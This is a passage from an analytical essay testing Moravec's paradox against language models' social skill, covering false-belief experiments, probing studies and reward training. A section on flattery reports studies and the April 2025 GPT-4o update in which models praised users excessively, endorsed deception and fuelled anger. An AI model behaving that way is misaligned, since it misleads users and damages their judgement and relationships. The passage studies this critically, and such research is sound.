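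Moravec noted in 1998 that an insect's genome is big enough to specify the connections of its hundred thousand nerve cells, whereas people have 100 billion nerve cells and only a few billion bits of genome. He inferred that the human brain starts out like a block of marble, which learning carves into shape. But if people learn most of what they can do within a lifetime, the age of a skill is a weaker guide to its difficulty than he assumed, because a person may learn very old and very new skills using much of the same machinery.

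The best defence of Moravec here is Zador's view that much behaviour is inborn even though the genome is small. A colt can walk within hours of birth and a newborn spider is ready to hunt, before either has had time to learn much. Some species of deer mice dig longer and more complex burrows than others, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Short rules can evidently produce complicated behaviour, and natural selection has acted on such rules in quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years.

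The small size of the genome therefore doesn't show that its contents are easy to rediscover. A safe's combination fits on a scrap of paper, but a thief may need years to find it by trial and error. Erdil's comparison of brains and machines supports this. He estimates that a brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations by the age of 30. The leading AI systems of 2024 used more operations and far more data in training, but people were still better at many things. The brain must therefore have better methods for at least some tasks, and the oldest tasks are a reasonable place to look for them.

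This defence works well for walking but much less well for theory of mind. Heyes accepts that babies are born with some social tendencies. Newborns turn their heads further to follow a face-like pattern than to follow the same pattern upside down, and they suck harder to hear speech than to hear artificial sounds. She regards these tendencies as small adjustments that direct a child's attention to people, from whom the child then learns the rest. A machine trained on human writing doesn't need them, because all its training data already comes from people.

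Because the genome is small, different skills also probably share the same design. Zador notes that the parts of the brain that handle sight and hearing have similar wiring, which may come from a common pattern repeated across the cortex. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) suggests that evolution tends to find simple, reusable circuits when it has to fit the instructions for a whole brain into a small genome. The more circuits skills share, the less sense it makes to give each skill its own age. Much of the wiring that people use for language is probably as old as the wiring of other mammals, even if language itself is young.

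### Rebuilding a skill or copying its results

Moravec's argument also assumes that a machine must match the computing that the brain devotes to a skill. That is a natural assumption for a roboticist, whose machine has to cross a real room. Zador makes a similar assumption explicitly. He grants that an aeroplane flies faster and farther than a bird, but points out that it can't dive into water for a fish or swoop silently on a mouse. He argues that people want an intelligent machine to match human abilities in particular, and that only a machine with a structure like the brain's can do so.

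In 2019, Zador argued from evolutionary age that language and reasoning might be fairly easy to achieve once a machine had the foundations that even a mouse has, and that the gap between AI and a mouse might be larger than the gap between a mouse and a person. He was right that language would be relatively easy. But the programs that mastered it did so without first gaining a mouse's abilities, and they still lacked some of them, such as building a nest.

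These programs could skip that stage because they learned from what people had already written. A writer who mentions a colleague's lowered eyes has already used the old parts of the brain to notice them and judge that they matter, and the sentence records the result. A program that learns from enough such sentences can pick up how situations, feelings and replies go together without being able to see a face.

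Copying is likely to fail in the same way a map does when the ground has changed. If a landslide has carried the path away, a surveyor could cope better than a walker who only reads maps. Reasoning models made this kind of mistake when they predicted that Adu would look on the chest, although the flower was in plain view on a suitcase. Moravec could fairly say that a program would have to rebuild much of the mechanism that produced the text to answer well in every situation, however unusual. This may be true, and it may explain why models are brittle. But it applies only to the last and hardest part of the skill, and he forecast that the whole skill would come late.

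Research on deaf people suggests that theory of mind is unusually easy to copy from words. Deaf adults without a conventional language had watched people for decades and still had trouble reasoning about other people's false beliefs. They had missed out on conversation, including talk about what people think and want, and written text contains a lot of such talk. If people learn to explain mistaken beliefs largely through language, it is less surprising that a machine can too. This holds even if Strickland and Jacob are right that children need some inborn mind-reading to get started. Children have to work out what a speaker means from very few examples, while a language model can make up for lacking that inborn ability by learning from far more language than any child hears.

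Copying works much less well for manual skills. A film of a waiter carrying a tray shows where his fingers went, but not how hard they gripped or what he felt when a glass began to slide. A robot that learns from the film has to learn these things on its own. Moravec's assumption is much closer to the truth for these skills, which may be why his forecasts for robots were better than his forecast for conversation.

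Even where a machine has to rebuild a skill, the time evolution took may be a poor measure of how long engineers will need. Natural selection is slow. Erdil mentions that even antibiotic resistance, which is about as useful to a bacterium as a trait can be, may take hundreds of generations to spread in the laboratory. Zador calls the training of artificial networks "supervised evolution", because it has to do the work of both evolution and individual learning, and he thinks it may be much faster than natural evolution. A very old skill may have taken a long time to evolve partly because nobody was trying to produce it.

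### Which tasks count as evidence

The objections so far accept that there is a pattern to explain, but Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, doubts that there is one. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he argues that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks and plot how hard each is for people against how hard it is for AI.

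Narayanan expects that plotting how hard tasks are for people against how hard they are for machines would show no clear pattern. Many tasks are easy for both, such as judging how bright a picture is, but programmers solve them without writing papers about it. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or reading an undeciphered script, and serious researchers mostly avoid them. Researchers discuss the remaining tasks, which are easy for one and hard for the other. Anyone who looks only at these will see an inverse relation, even if there is none among tasks as a whole.

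This is a strong objection to the popular version of the paradox. It is weaker against Moravec's forecast, because he was comparing abilities that people have and might want a machine to take over. The existence of undeciphered scripts is no evidence about whether machines would master conversation or walking first. He also chose his three peaks when machines were still bad at all of them, so they are a fair test of his forecast. But three cases are far too few to establish a general law, and he was wrong about one of them.

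Narayanan also objects to the idea that reasoning is easy because it is new. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, a planner from the 1970s that worked out how to stack blocks. Such programs do well when someone has specified all the rules, as in chess, but fail in ordinary situations, where reasoning depends on common sense. If reasoning relies on much older knowledge, as Moravec granted, a machine can't learn to reason without that knowledge, and how recently reasoning evolved is a weak guide to its difficulty. Narayanan suspects that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning.

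Language models can answer everyday questions about why someone would carry an umbrella or put candles on a table, so they have evidently acquired a good deal of common sense. But they got it mainly from text, without first learning to see or move. Their trouble with rotated numbers and the view from behind a partition suggests that some of that foundation is missing. Still, they reason about ordinary life far better than either Moravec's account or Narayanan's would lead one to expect of a machine without that foundation.

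Narayanan's own explanation doesn't involve evolution. He suggests that a lack of quick, accurate feedback holds machines back in fields such as law. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once which ones it won, but there is no similar way to check millions of legal arguments. In other fields, such as medicine, the limit may be how much people know.

He also points to computer vision, which people used to cite as an example of the paradox. Seeing is one of the oldest skills, but machines became much better at recognising objects around 2012 and 2013. Most of the scientific ideas behind this improvement dated from the 1980s, before Moravec published his book, but researchers had lacked a way to run them on graphics processors, chips that perform many calculations at once.

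The last point partly supports Moravec, who had always said that robot vision mainly lacked computing power. But in his theory vision is hard because it evolved long ago, and machines could recognise objects about a decade before they could converse fluently. The theory can account for this only by dividing vision into parts, some of which remain hard. That may be correct, since models still do badly on some simple visual puzzles, but the theory doesn't predict which parts machines will master first.

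### Whether the newness of language rescues the argument

Erdil argues that chatbots do not refute Moravec. Language is new in evolutionary terms, so it is no surprise that fluent chatbots came before independent robots. On this view, Moravec's argument was sound, but he misapplied it by listing language and social interaction among the old skills.

This reply has some merit. Language is much younger than walking or seeing, and an author can misapply a sound theory. The reply also partly predates the chatbots, because Zador called language potentially easy three years before ChatGPT. But his condition was that the machine first have an animal's foundations, and the chatbots did not meet it.

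The main difficulty is that almost every human activity combines old and new skills. Speaking is new, but working out what a listener wants may be old. Folding towels is also new, but it relies on much older abilities to see and to use the hands. To predict an activity's difficulty from its age, we have to decide which of its parts determines that age. The table shows the results of two possible rules, assuming for now that theory of mind is old.

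| Task | Newest skill involved | Prediction from the newest skill | Oldest skill involved | Prediction from the oldest skill | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long division | Arithmetic | Early | Arithmetic | Early | Early |
| Folding towels | Handling cloth | Early | Seeing and grasping | Late | Late |
| Consoling a stranger in writing | Language | Early | Theory of mind | Late | Early |

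Neither rule explains both chatbots and household robots. If a task is only as old as the newest skill it needs, we should expect good chatbots early, but good household robots too. If it is as old as the oldest skill it needs, we should expect slow progress on both. Erdil's reply uses the first rule for conversation, while the usual explanation of why robots are clumsy uses the second. Anyone free to switch between the rules can explain any result. If chatbots had stayed as bad as Eugene Goostman, the same theory could have explained that by saying that understanding people is an ancient skill.

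Psychologists face a similar problem when they explain what makes people unique. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) complain that a theory has no predictive power if it proposes a separate evolutionary change for each ability after the fact. They also describe theory of mind as a continuum from predicting simple actions to attributing complex beliefs. If they are right, theory of mind may have no single date to put in the table.

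A defender of Moravec can stay consistent only by accepting Heyes's account. If people teach each other explicit theory of mind through language, then a machine needs no evolutionarily old social skill to console a stranger in writing, and the second rule gives the right answer for all three tasks. But this version of the argument would be seriously weakened if psychologists showed convincingly that infants and apes attribute beliefs in the same way as adults.

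This account also predicts that language models will do well at the parts of mind-reading that people acquire through language and badly at the parts that people manage without it. The prediction mostly holds. Deaf adults without a conventional language could work out what another person sees but had trouble with false beliefs, whereas language models handle most false-belief stories but often misjudge what another person sees.

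This is the best evidence for the rescue, but data abundance predicts the same pattern without reference to evolution. Whatever people learn through language must be present in language, where a model can learn it too. To choose between the two explanations, we need to look at skills for which they predict different results, such as an old skill that people have recorded in great detail or a new one that they have hardly recorded.

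## How text and human approval teach a model social skill

Data abundance can explain why language models are good with people only if predicting text teaches them something about people. That isn't obvious, because during pretraining nobody tells a model what a belief is or whether a reply was kind. The training software only measures how well the model predicted each next word and adjusts the model to predict slightly better.

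### What a false belief is worth in pretraining

Researchers call this measure the loss. The loss on a word is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, and training lowers the average:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + ... + log p_N) / N

N is the number of words in the text, and p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model assigned to the actual words. Models predict tokens, but whole words make the arithmetic easier to follow. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0 for a word assigned a probability of 100%, 0.69 for one assigned 50%, and 4.61 for one assigned 1%.

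Suppose the training text contains this story: "Nora put the birthday cake in the fridge and drove off to pick up her son. While she was out, her husband carried it down to the cellar. As soon as she got home, Nora went straight to the fridge." The last word depends on what Nora believes. The table gives made-up probabilities for two models.

| What the model keeps track of | "fridge" | "cellar" | Other words | Loss on "fridge" |
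|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Nora knows | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.22 |
| Only where the cake is | 15% | 80% | 5% | 1.90 |

The second model's loss on the last word is 1.67 higher, so training favours changes that make it more like the first, even though the story never mentions a belief. But the story has 40 words, and if the models predict the other 39 equally well, their average losses differ by only 1.67 / 40 = 0.04. Spelling and grammar affect nearly every word, so we should expect a model to learn them long before it can follow what Nora knows.

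A model could also lower its loss without learning anything about beliefs. It could follow the rule that people look for things where they left them, which gives the right word here and fails only if Nora hears about the move, for example because her husband phones her. Suppose she doesn't hear about it in nine out of ten such stories. With the same probabilities, a model that tracks only the cake has a loss 1.67 higher than necessary in those nine stories, or 1.51 higher on average across all ten. A model that follows the rule has that extra loss in only one story out of ten, or 0.17 on average. Following the rule therefore achieves eight ninths of the possible improvement.

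The rule probably fits real text too, because writers seldom mention that somebody moved a cake unless the move will cause confusion. That may be why o1-preview did so badly on stories where the character was right.

### What people write down and what they leave out

A great many texts depend on what somebody thinks or wants. Romeo's suicide makes sense only to a reader who knows he believes Juliet is dead. A letter of apology explains what the writer meant and how she thinks the reader felt. On an advice forum, a man describes a quarrel with his sister and guesses at her motives, and strangers tell him what she probably wanted. In an online argument, the reply to a tactless remark shows how somebody took it. The next words in all these texts depend partly on somebody's state of mind, so a model that can work out that state of mind will predict them better.

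People write about motives and feelings partly because nobody can see them, and they tend to leave out what everyone can see, which researchers call reporting bias. In *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024) note that text underrepresents facts like the typical yellow color of bananas and the roundness of wheels. If so, a model should learn more from text about why someone left a party than about where she was standing.

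Their test measures social, physical and spatial knowledge in the same 20 models, so the three can be compared. Each of its 4,374 items has two contexts and two sentences. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left in the first context and right in the second. The model should give "The piano is right of Ali" a higher probability after the first context, and "The piano is left of Ali" a higher probability after the second. A model that ignores the context scores 50%. The table shows seven of the test's eleven areas.

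| Area of knowledge | Average of 20 models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Social interactions, such as being polite or rude | 86% | 100% |
| Social properties, such as being trustworthy | 84% | 100% |
| Behaviour of materials, such as what one can fold or pour | 82% | 91% |
| Social relations, such as who is whose boss | 76% | 99% |
| Properties of agents, such as what someone prefers | 68% | 98% |
| Physical interactions, such as dropping or lifting | 67% | 91% |
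| Spatial relations, such as left and right | 62% | 96% |

The models scored 14 percentage points below people on social interactions and 34 below on spatial relations. Moravec's argument could be consistent with the larger spatial gap, since animals presumably had to find their way around before they had companions to deal with. But it gives no reason to expect a machine without any spatial sense to do so well on the social items.

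Reporting bias explains the two ends of the table better than the middle. The models did badly on properties of agents, such as what someone prefers, even though preferences can't be seen any more than other states of mind can. They did well on folding and pouring, which anyone can see. This may be partly because some items are easy to answer by association. "Polite" often appears near "respect", and "liquid" near "pour". An item about preferences might say that someone likes the first of two objects less than the second, and ask which one she prefers. Both objects appear in both versions of the item, so the model has to keep track of which one she likes less.

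Ivanova and colleagues checked this with a simple program that compares only which words tend to appear together, ignoring their order. Language models tended to get the same items right as the program did, but the program did not predict people's answers. Word association doesn't fully explain the models' results, because differences between the areas remained after the researchers allowed for wording and design. The models were all from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would surely score higher. Still, the test suggests that models learn the ordinary meaning of social behaviour from text more easily than they learn to follow who wants what.

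### Working out who is writing

An author's beliefs and aims also affect what comes next in a text. If a text begins by presenting evidence that rutabagas are sentient, a model can predict the rest only by guessing what else its author would believe. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022), the source of this example, argues that models sometimes form partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect what the models write.

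Andreas demonstrated the idea with an imaginary encyclopaedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements, others believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article is an unsigned list of ten statements that its author believes. He trained a small network to predict the text of 10,000 such articles.

The network then generated its own articles. In 31% of them every statement fitted the first kind of author, in 33% every statement fitted the second, and the rest fitted only an author who believes everything. Andreas could identify an article's kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal numbers at the fifth token. When he initially set these numbers to their average for the first kind of author, the network's output matched that author's beliefs 89% of the time. The network had learned to distinguish and imitate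 the authors only because this helped it predict what they would write.

Real authors differ in far more ways, but something similar happened in 2017 when Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. One of the network's 4,096 internal units tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and its value alone distinguished favourable from unfavourable reviews with 92% accuracy. Fixing the unit at a high value made the network write praise, and fixing it at a low value made it write complaints.

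Liking a pair of trousers is a simple state of mind, and Andreas doesn't claim that models reliably represent more complex ones. In one of his examples, someone writes that they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, and GPT-3 continues the sentence with the claim that she always made it for them when they were a child. No author with consistent beliefs would write that. But the same model correctly predicted that a physicist would expect a leaf and a bowling ball to fall equally fast in a vacuum, and that someone who had never seen the demonstration would expect the ball to land first.

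If Andreas is right, a chatbot's ability to answer a worried stranger comes from the same skill. The wording of the stranger's message is evidence of what he believes and wants. A model that has learned to use such evidence to predict an author's next sentence can also use it to choose a reply.

### Whether language is enough

A model needs far more text than a child to learn this. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, cite estimates that children hear 3 to 11 million words a year, or 30 to 110 million by the age of ten. GPT-3 trained on more than 200 billion. Even with the higher estimate for the child, the ratio is:

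200,000,000,000 words / 110,000,000 words ≈ 1,800

With the lower estimate, the ratio is about 6,700. The gap has widened since, because Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. At roughly three quarters of a word per token, that is about 100,000 times as many words as the higher estimate for a ten-year-old.

The ratio shows that a model can learn to do well with people in a way no child could. It doesn't mean that the child's brain learns 1,800 times as efficiently from the same material, because she has other advantages. She hears "your brother is cross with you" while her brother is glaring at her, and she can ask why.

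Trott and colleagues tested how well a learner could track other people's beliefs from exposure to language alone. They wrote 192 versions of 12 new false-belief stories. In one, Sean puts a book in a box, and Anna moves it to a basket, either while he watches or while he is in the kitchen. The story ends with "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the". GPT-3 gave the higher probability to the right place, where the character would believe the object to be, 74.5% of the time, and people named it 82.7% of the time. Whether the character had seen the move helped predict people's answers even after accounting for GPT-3's probabilities. They concluded that exposure to language may explain part of the human ability, but that people must rely on something else too.

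Both scores depend on choices the researchers made. The version of GPT-3 they tested had received extra training in following instructions. When they instead let the models write the missing word, it scored 73.4%, and a version with only pretraining scored 60.4%. They also excluded nearly half of the 1,156 human participants, mostly for failing to say where the object really was at the start and at the end. Without exclusions, people scored 55.8%. Excluding inattentive people is reasonable, but the difference between 74.5% and 82.7% is weak evidence about what language can't teach.

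Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, later gave the same stories to 41 models whose weights anyone can download. Only 14 reliably changed their answers according to what the character had seen. The best scored 74.5%, the same as GPT-3, and the average was 56.4%, not much better than guessing. Scores rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size.

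These are small models by today's standards, and current reasoning models pass the standard stories easily. But companies don't disclose how they trained the current models, so their success is weak evidence of what a model can learn from text alone.

People and models were both more likely to say that the character had a false belief if the last sentence contained "thinks", and the effect was as strong in people as in the average model. This is a sensible inference, because someone who knows that the book is in the box would normally say that Sean *knows* it is there, so "Sean thinks" hints that he is wrong. Models can learn this from how people use the word. But working out what Sean saw requires keeping track of everyone in the scene, and people did this much better than any of the 41 models.

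### How the skill develops during training

Some developers publish copies of a model saved at different points in its training, so researchers can see when a skill appears. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, compared two such families, OLMo 2 and Pythia. The Pythia models, trained on about a tenth as much text as OLMo 2, stayed at chance on false-belief stories whatever their size. The smallest OLMo 2 model did no better, despite training on more text. The two larger OLMo 2 models improved, but only late in pretraining. A parallel study found that OLMo 2 learned grammar much earlier. We would expect this order from the example of Nora's cake, where the belief affects one word in forty.

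Models generally learned to report facts about a scene, such as who moved the shovel and where it ended up, before they did well on questions about characters' beliefs. But their answers did not reflect a fully coherent picture of the scene. When Rivière and colleagues asked about the character who had moved the object, and so must know where it was, the largest model's answers still depended on whether the other character had been watching. GPT-3.5 had made a similar mistake about Mark, who moved the cat himself.

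The larger OLMo 2 models also relied too much on the hint in "thinks". After the main stage of pretraining, they did better than chance on false-belief stories only if the last sentence contained that word. Without it, they usually predicted that the character would go to the object's real location.

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) found the same effect across 17 models, with the word "think" helping when the character was mistaken and hurting when the character was right. By altering a model's internal numbers, the researchers isolated a pattern in them that was associated with "think" and caused this behaviour. They also searched OLMo 2's training data for the stories and did not find them, so the model cannot have memorised the answers.

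Larger models did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones. This looks much like the shortcut in the arithmetic about Nora, where a model does well by assuming that a character who could be mistaken is mistaken. Training in step-by-step reasoning strengthened the effect of "thinks", but training in following instructions weakened it somewhat. Kouwenhoven and colleagues don't conclude that the models lack theory of mind. They think learned associations can help or interfere with real reasoning about beliefs. People's answers show a milder form of the same effect.

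### Beliefs inside the model

Correct answers can't show whether a model keeps a character's belief separate from the facts, so researchers examine the model's internal numbers with a probe, a simple formula fitted to pick out one piece of information. In a 2024 experiment described in *Agentic Large Language Models*, Zhu and colleagues gave false-belief stories to two small models. Their probes could read off both what was true in the story and what the main character believed. Changing the numbers that carried the belief changed the models' answers, even to kinds of question the probe hadn't been trained on, so the models were using this information rather than just containing it.

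In another 2024 study, Bortoletto and colleagues found that larger models and those trained to follow instructions had more accurate internal representations of beliefs. But these representations were brittle, as the models' answers are. Irrelevant changes in wording disrupted the models' representation of a character's belief much more than their representation of the facts.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out much of the procedure Llama 3 uses to track what characters believe. In a typical story, Bob fills one opaque container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. As it reads the story, the model labels each character, container and drink as first or second, and stores the three labels together at the drink. When a question asks what Carla believes her container holds, the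 model uses "second character, second container" to find "second drink", then looks back in the text for the word "coffee".

To test this account, Prakash and colleagues copied the model's internal numbers from another story into its processing of Carla's story. The other story had new drinks and reversed the order of the characters, so its answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. When they copied the numbers from a late stage of the computation, the model answered "tea" to the question about Carla. When they copied them from an earlier stage, it answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories but was the first drink in Carla's. At that earlier stage, the model had evidently worked out which position to look in but had not yet fetched the drink.

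If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model creates another label that links the two of them and uses it to give Bob her information. This systematic method is hard to reconcile with the idea that models only repeat familiar stories. But the evidence is limited, because each experiment used 80 simple stories that the model already answered correctly, and the stories stated outright who could see whom. GPT-4 had trouble working this out in the transparent container story.

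A model could use this procedure for more than reasoning about minds. It could use the same labels to track which parcel went to which address, and Prakash and colleagues think that it uses such lookbacks widely. That may be why predicting text produces some theory of mind. Almost any long text is easier to predict if the model tracks who did what, and for theory of mind it only needs to track who saw each action as well.

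*Mechanist* (2026), a paper about an AI system that investigates how models work, provides weaker evidence. It reports that components for handling beliefs form during the pretraining of a small Pythia model, and that amplifying the right component while the model runs stops it from confusing a belief with a fact. Yet Rivière and colleagues found that Pythia models performed at chance on false-belief stories. The results are compatible because the *Mechanist* experiment concerned beliefs that the text states, while the stories require the model to infer them. Finding a "belief component" in a model therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can follow a false-belief story such as the one about Sally and Anne.

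In *Decomposing Theory of Mind* (2025), Chulo and Joshi altered the internal numbers of Gemma 3, a small Google model, to improve its answers about beliefs. The change strengthened activity they associate with emotion and weakened activity they associate with analysis, and they concluded that emotional understanding underlies theory of mind in such models. But the abstract in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the accuracy as 32.5% before the change and 46.7% after. The test compared one right answer with one wrong one, so guessing would score 50%, and the altered model was still not good at theory of mind.

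### Training on approval

Pretraining teaches a model what people would write, which often differs from what a considerate person would write. If a lonely man posts on a forum where people usually mock newcomers, the most probable reply is mockery. Similarly, the chess program Maia, which van der Meulen and colleagues describe, learned from human games to play like a person of a given strength. In positions with several sensible moves, it predicts the human player's choice about half the time. Someone who wants to win would do better with a program that had learned which moves work.

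For conversation, developers use people's opinions of the replies in place of wins and losses. Keller and Eisenmann trace the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to work published in 2017 and 2022. In its usual form it has three steps:

1. The language model writes two answers to the same message, and a person chooses the better one.

2. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to give every answer a score that predicts such choices.

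3. They train the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

The reward model turns the scores of two answers, A and B, into a probability:

probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose a woman writes that her father has died and she can't face sorting his clothes. Answer A says there is no deadline and suggests asking a friend to sit with her while she fills one box. Answer B lists charities that collect clothes. If the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, the difference of 1.5 gives a predicted probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 82%, that a person will prefer A. Equal scores would give 50%.

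The reward model learns as the language model did in pretraining. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. The loss is 0.20 if she picks A and 1.70 if she picks B, in which case training moves the two scores closer together.

The raters only have to recognise a comforting reply, not explain what makes it comforting. A reward model trained on their judgments can then score millions of replies that no person has read. Programmers don't have to build the model of people's feelings that Moravec thought a robot would need.

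Training on human approval can make a model seem much more useful. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model can't have contained more information about people than GPT-3, but it had learned to use what it had in the way people wanted.

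Approval may also improve the understanding itself. Max van Duijn and colleagues suggested in 2023 that post-training works like the social pressure that teaches people to cooperate, because it rewards a model for grasping what the user means. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this and found that training models to follow instructions raised the odds of a correct answer to a false-belief story by about 40%, which would take a model from 60% correct to about 68%. Rivière and colleagues saw the clearest improvement on stories where the character is mistaken and the word "thinks" is missing, which are the best test of whether a model can follow a character's belief.

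This training also included examples of good answers, so the improvement may not have come from approval. It also built on what the model had already learned in pretraining. Post-training appears to draw out a model's social skill more than create it.

### When people prefer flattery

Raters can tell whether a reply pleases them, but often can't tell whether it is right. Suppose a man shows a chatbot an angry email he plans to send to his boss. One reply warns him that it could cost him his job. The other calls the email brave and says he deserves better. If 60% of raters prefer the second reply, the reward model will learn to score it 0.41 higher, because that difference corresponds to a 60% probability of being preferred.

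Training can turn this slight preference into a habit. If it fully succeeds in balancing the score against the penalty for drifting, the result is:

odds after training = odds before × e^(difference in score / β)

Here β sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the model was equally likely to give either reply before training, so the odds were 1 to 1. With β at 1, it will flatter the man 60% of the time, matching the raters' preferences. With β at 0.1, which is within the range developers use, the odds of flattery become e^(0.405 / 0.1), or about 58 to 1. The model will then flatter him 98% of the time, even though four in ten raters preferred the warning. Real training never exactly reaches this ideal balance, but it pushes in the same direction.

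In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic examined people's choices between answers and found that agreement with the user's stated views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one, and reward models sometimes scored it higher. Researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users.

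The problem became widely known after OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, that praised users excessively. OpenAI said the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. But users in a small trial had liked the new version, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

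The trial probably missed the problem because OpenAI had used human approval both to train the model and to judge whether the training had worked. A separate measure of flattery might have revealed it.

In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. To test how flattery affects people, they then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more.

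Steve Rathje and colleagues found a similar effect on political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people. After a short conversation with a chatbot that agreed with them, participants held more extreme views and were more certain of them, while a chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect. Participants considered the agreeable chatbot unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased.

In these experiments, the participants whom flattery had made less willing to apologise gave it higher ratings, so a company that trained on those ratings would get more flattery. Asking users for better ratings therefore won't solve the problem. The experiments measured what people felt and intended shortly after a conversation, so they don't show how many friendships flattery ends.

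Flattery takes some social skill, since the model has to recognise what a person hopes to hear, but it takes much less than good advice does. "You were right to be upset" pleases almost anyone who describes a quarrel, whatever the other person was thinking. To reward good advice directly, a developer would have to learn whether a user kept their job or two friends were speaking again a month later. Those outcomes take time to emerge and depend on much besides the advice, and few users would want a company to collect that information.

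## Age, data and feedback compared across human skills

A chess program, unlike a chatbot that gives advice, learns at the end of every game whether its moves worked. People have left plenty of records of both skills, in letters to advice columns and in books of tournament games. Records and checks could both affect how soon a machine catches up with people. Together with age, they give three rival rules:

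1. Age: machines first match people at the skills that natural selection has had the least time to refine.

2. Data abundance: machines first match people at the skills with the most records in the form in which a machine would exercise them.

3. Checkable feedback: machines first match people at the skills where a cheap, automatic check shows whether an attempt succeeded.

### What counts as a record or a check

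The data rule would explain nothing if a record counted as usable only once a machine had learned from it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points towards a better test in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Speech recognition relies on methods that engineers first developed so that people could understand a voice on the telephone, and photographs let people see a scene without being there. So we can ask whether a person could do the job from the recording alone. A typist can transcribe a recorded call, and anyone who can read can answer a letter. A film of hands at work fails this test because it leaves out touch. Brooks points out that people have never developed a way to capture, store and play back touch.

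A record must also include the response. Dialogue includes it automatically because the reply comes right after the message, but video of people's faces usually needs added labels.

For feedback, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a "verifier's law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, a computer can check many at once, the result of the check closely tracks quality, and the check can rank solutions as better or worse. A sum with an answer key meets the first four. A letter of condolence meets none of them very well, because people disagree about such letters, take time to read them, and can rate flattery highly. A reward model speeds up the rating without making it more accurate.

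Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks in AI are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular. Tasks that are hard to check therefore rarely get into his sample, so we need to look at skills that weren't chosen for being easy to check.

### Ten skills

The classification in this table is the author's own. Many of the ages are guesses, and someone else might choose ten other skills, so computing a correlation from these rows would make no sense. Narayanan's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* gives much the same reason for distrusting the paradox itself.

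| Skill | Rough age | Usable records | Automatic check | When machines matched people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A few thousand years | Not needed | Yes | 1950s |
| Chess | 1,500 years | Many | Yes | 1997 |
| Theorem proving | 2,500 years | Some | Yes, for formal proofs | Student level by 1965, contest gold medal in 2025 |
| Recognising faces | Tens of millions of years | Many | Only against labels | 2014 to 2018 |
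| Transcribing speech | Over 100,000 years for speech, far more for hearing | Many | Only against transcripts | 2016 to 2017 |
| Written social skill | Disputed | Very many | No | 2023 to 2024, on most tests |
| Walking | 370 million years | Few | Yes, in simulation | Partly |
| Handling objects | Tens of millions of years | Few | Slow, or unreliable in simulation | Not yet |
| Smell | Over 500 million years | Few | No | Not yet |
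| Running an organisation | A few thousand years | Few | No | Not yet |

The first two dates are easy to defend. Erdil dates machine multiplication of ten-digit numbers to the 1950s, when, as Moravec recalled, the first electronic computers did the work of thousands of clerks. The date for chess is when Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

Arithmetic fits the age rule, but there is a simpler explanation for why it was easy to automate. Schoolbooks already contained complete instructions for long division, so programmers only had to turn them into code. The data and feedback rules are about skills that nobody can spell out this way, so they explain little about arithmetic.

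### Faces and voices

Monkeys recognise each other's faces, so face recognition is probably tens of millions of years old, and by the age rule machines should have acquired it late. In 2014, Yaniv Taigman and colleagues at Facebook trained a network on 4.4 million labelled photographs of about 4,000 people. When judging whether two news photographs showed the same person, it was right 97.35% of the time, compared with about 97.5% for people. In 2018, P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues gave a harder test to programs and to forensic examiners, who match faces for a living, and the newest program did better than the median examiner.

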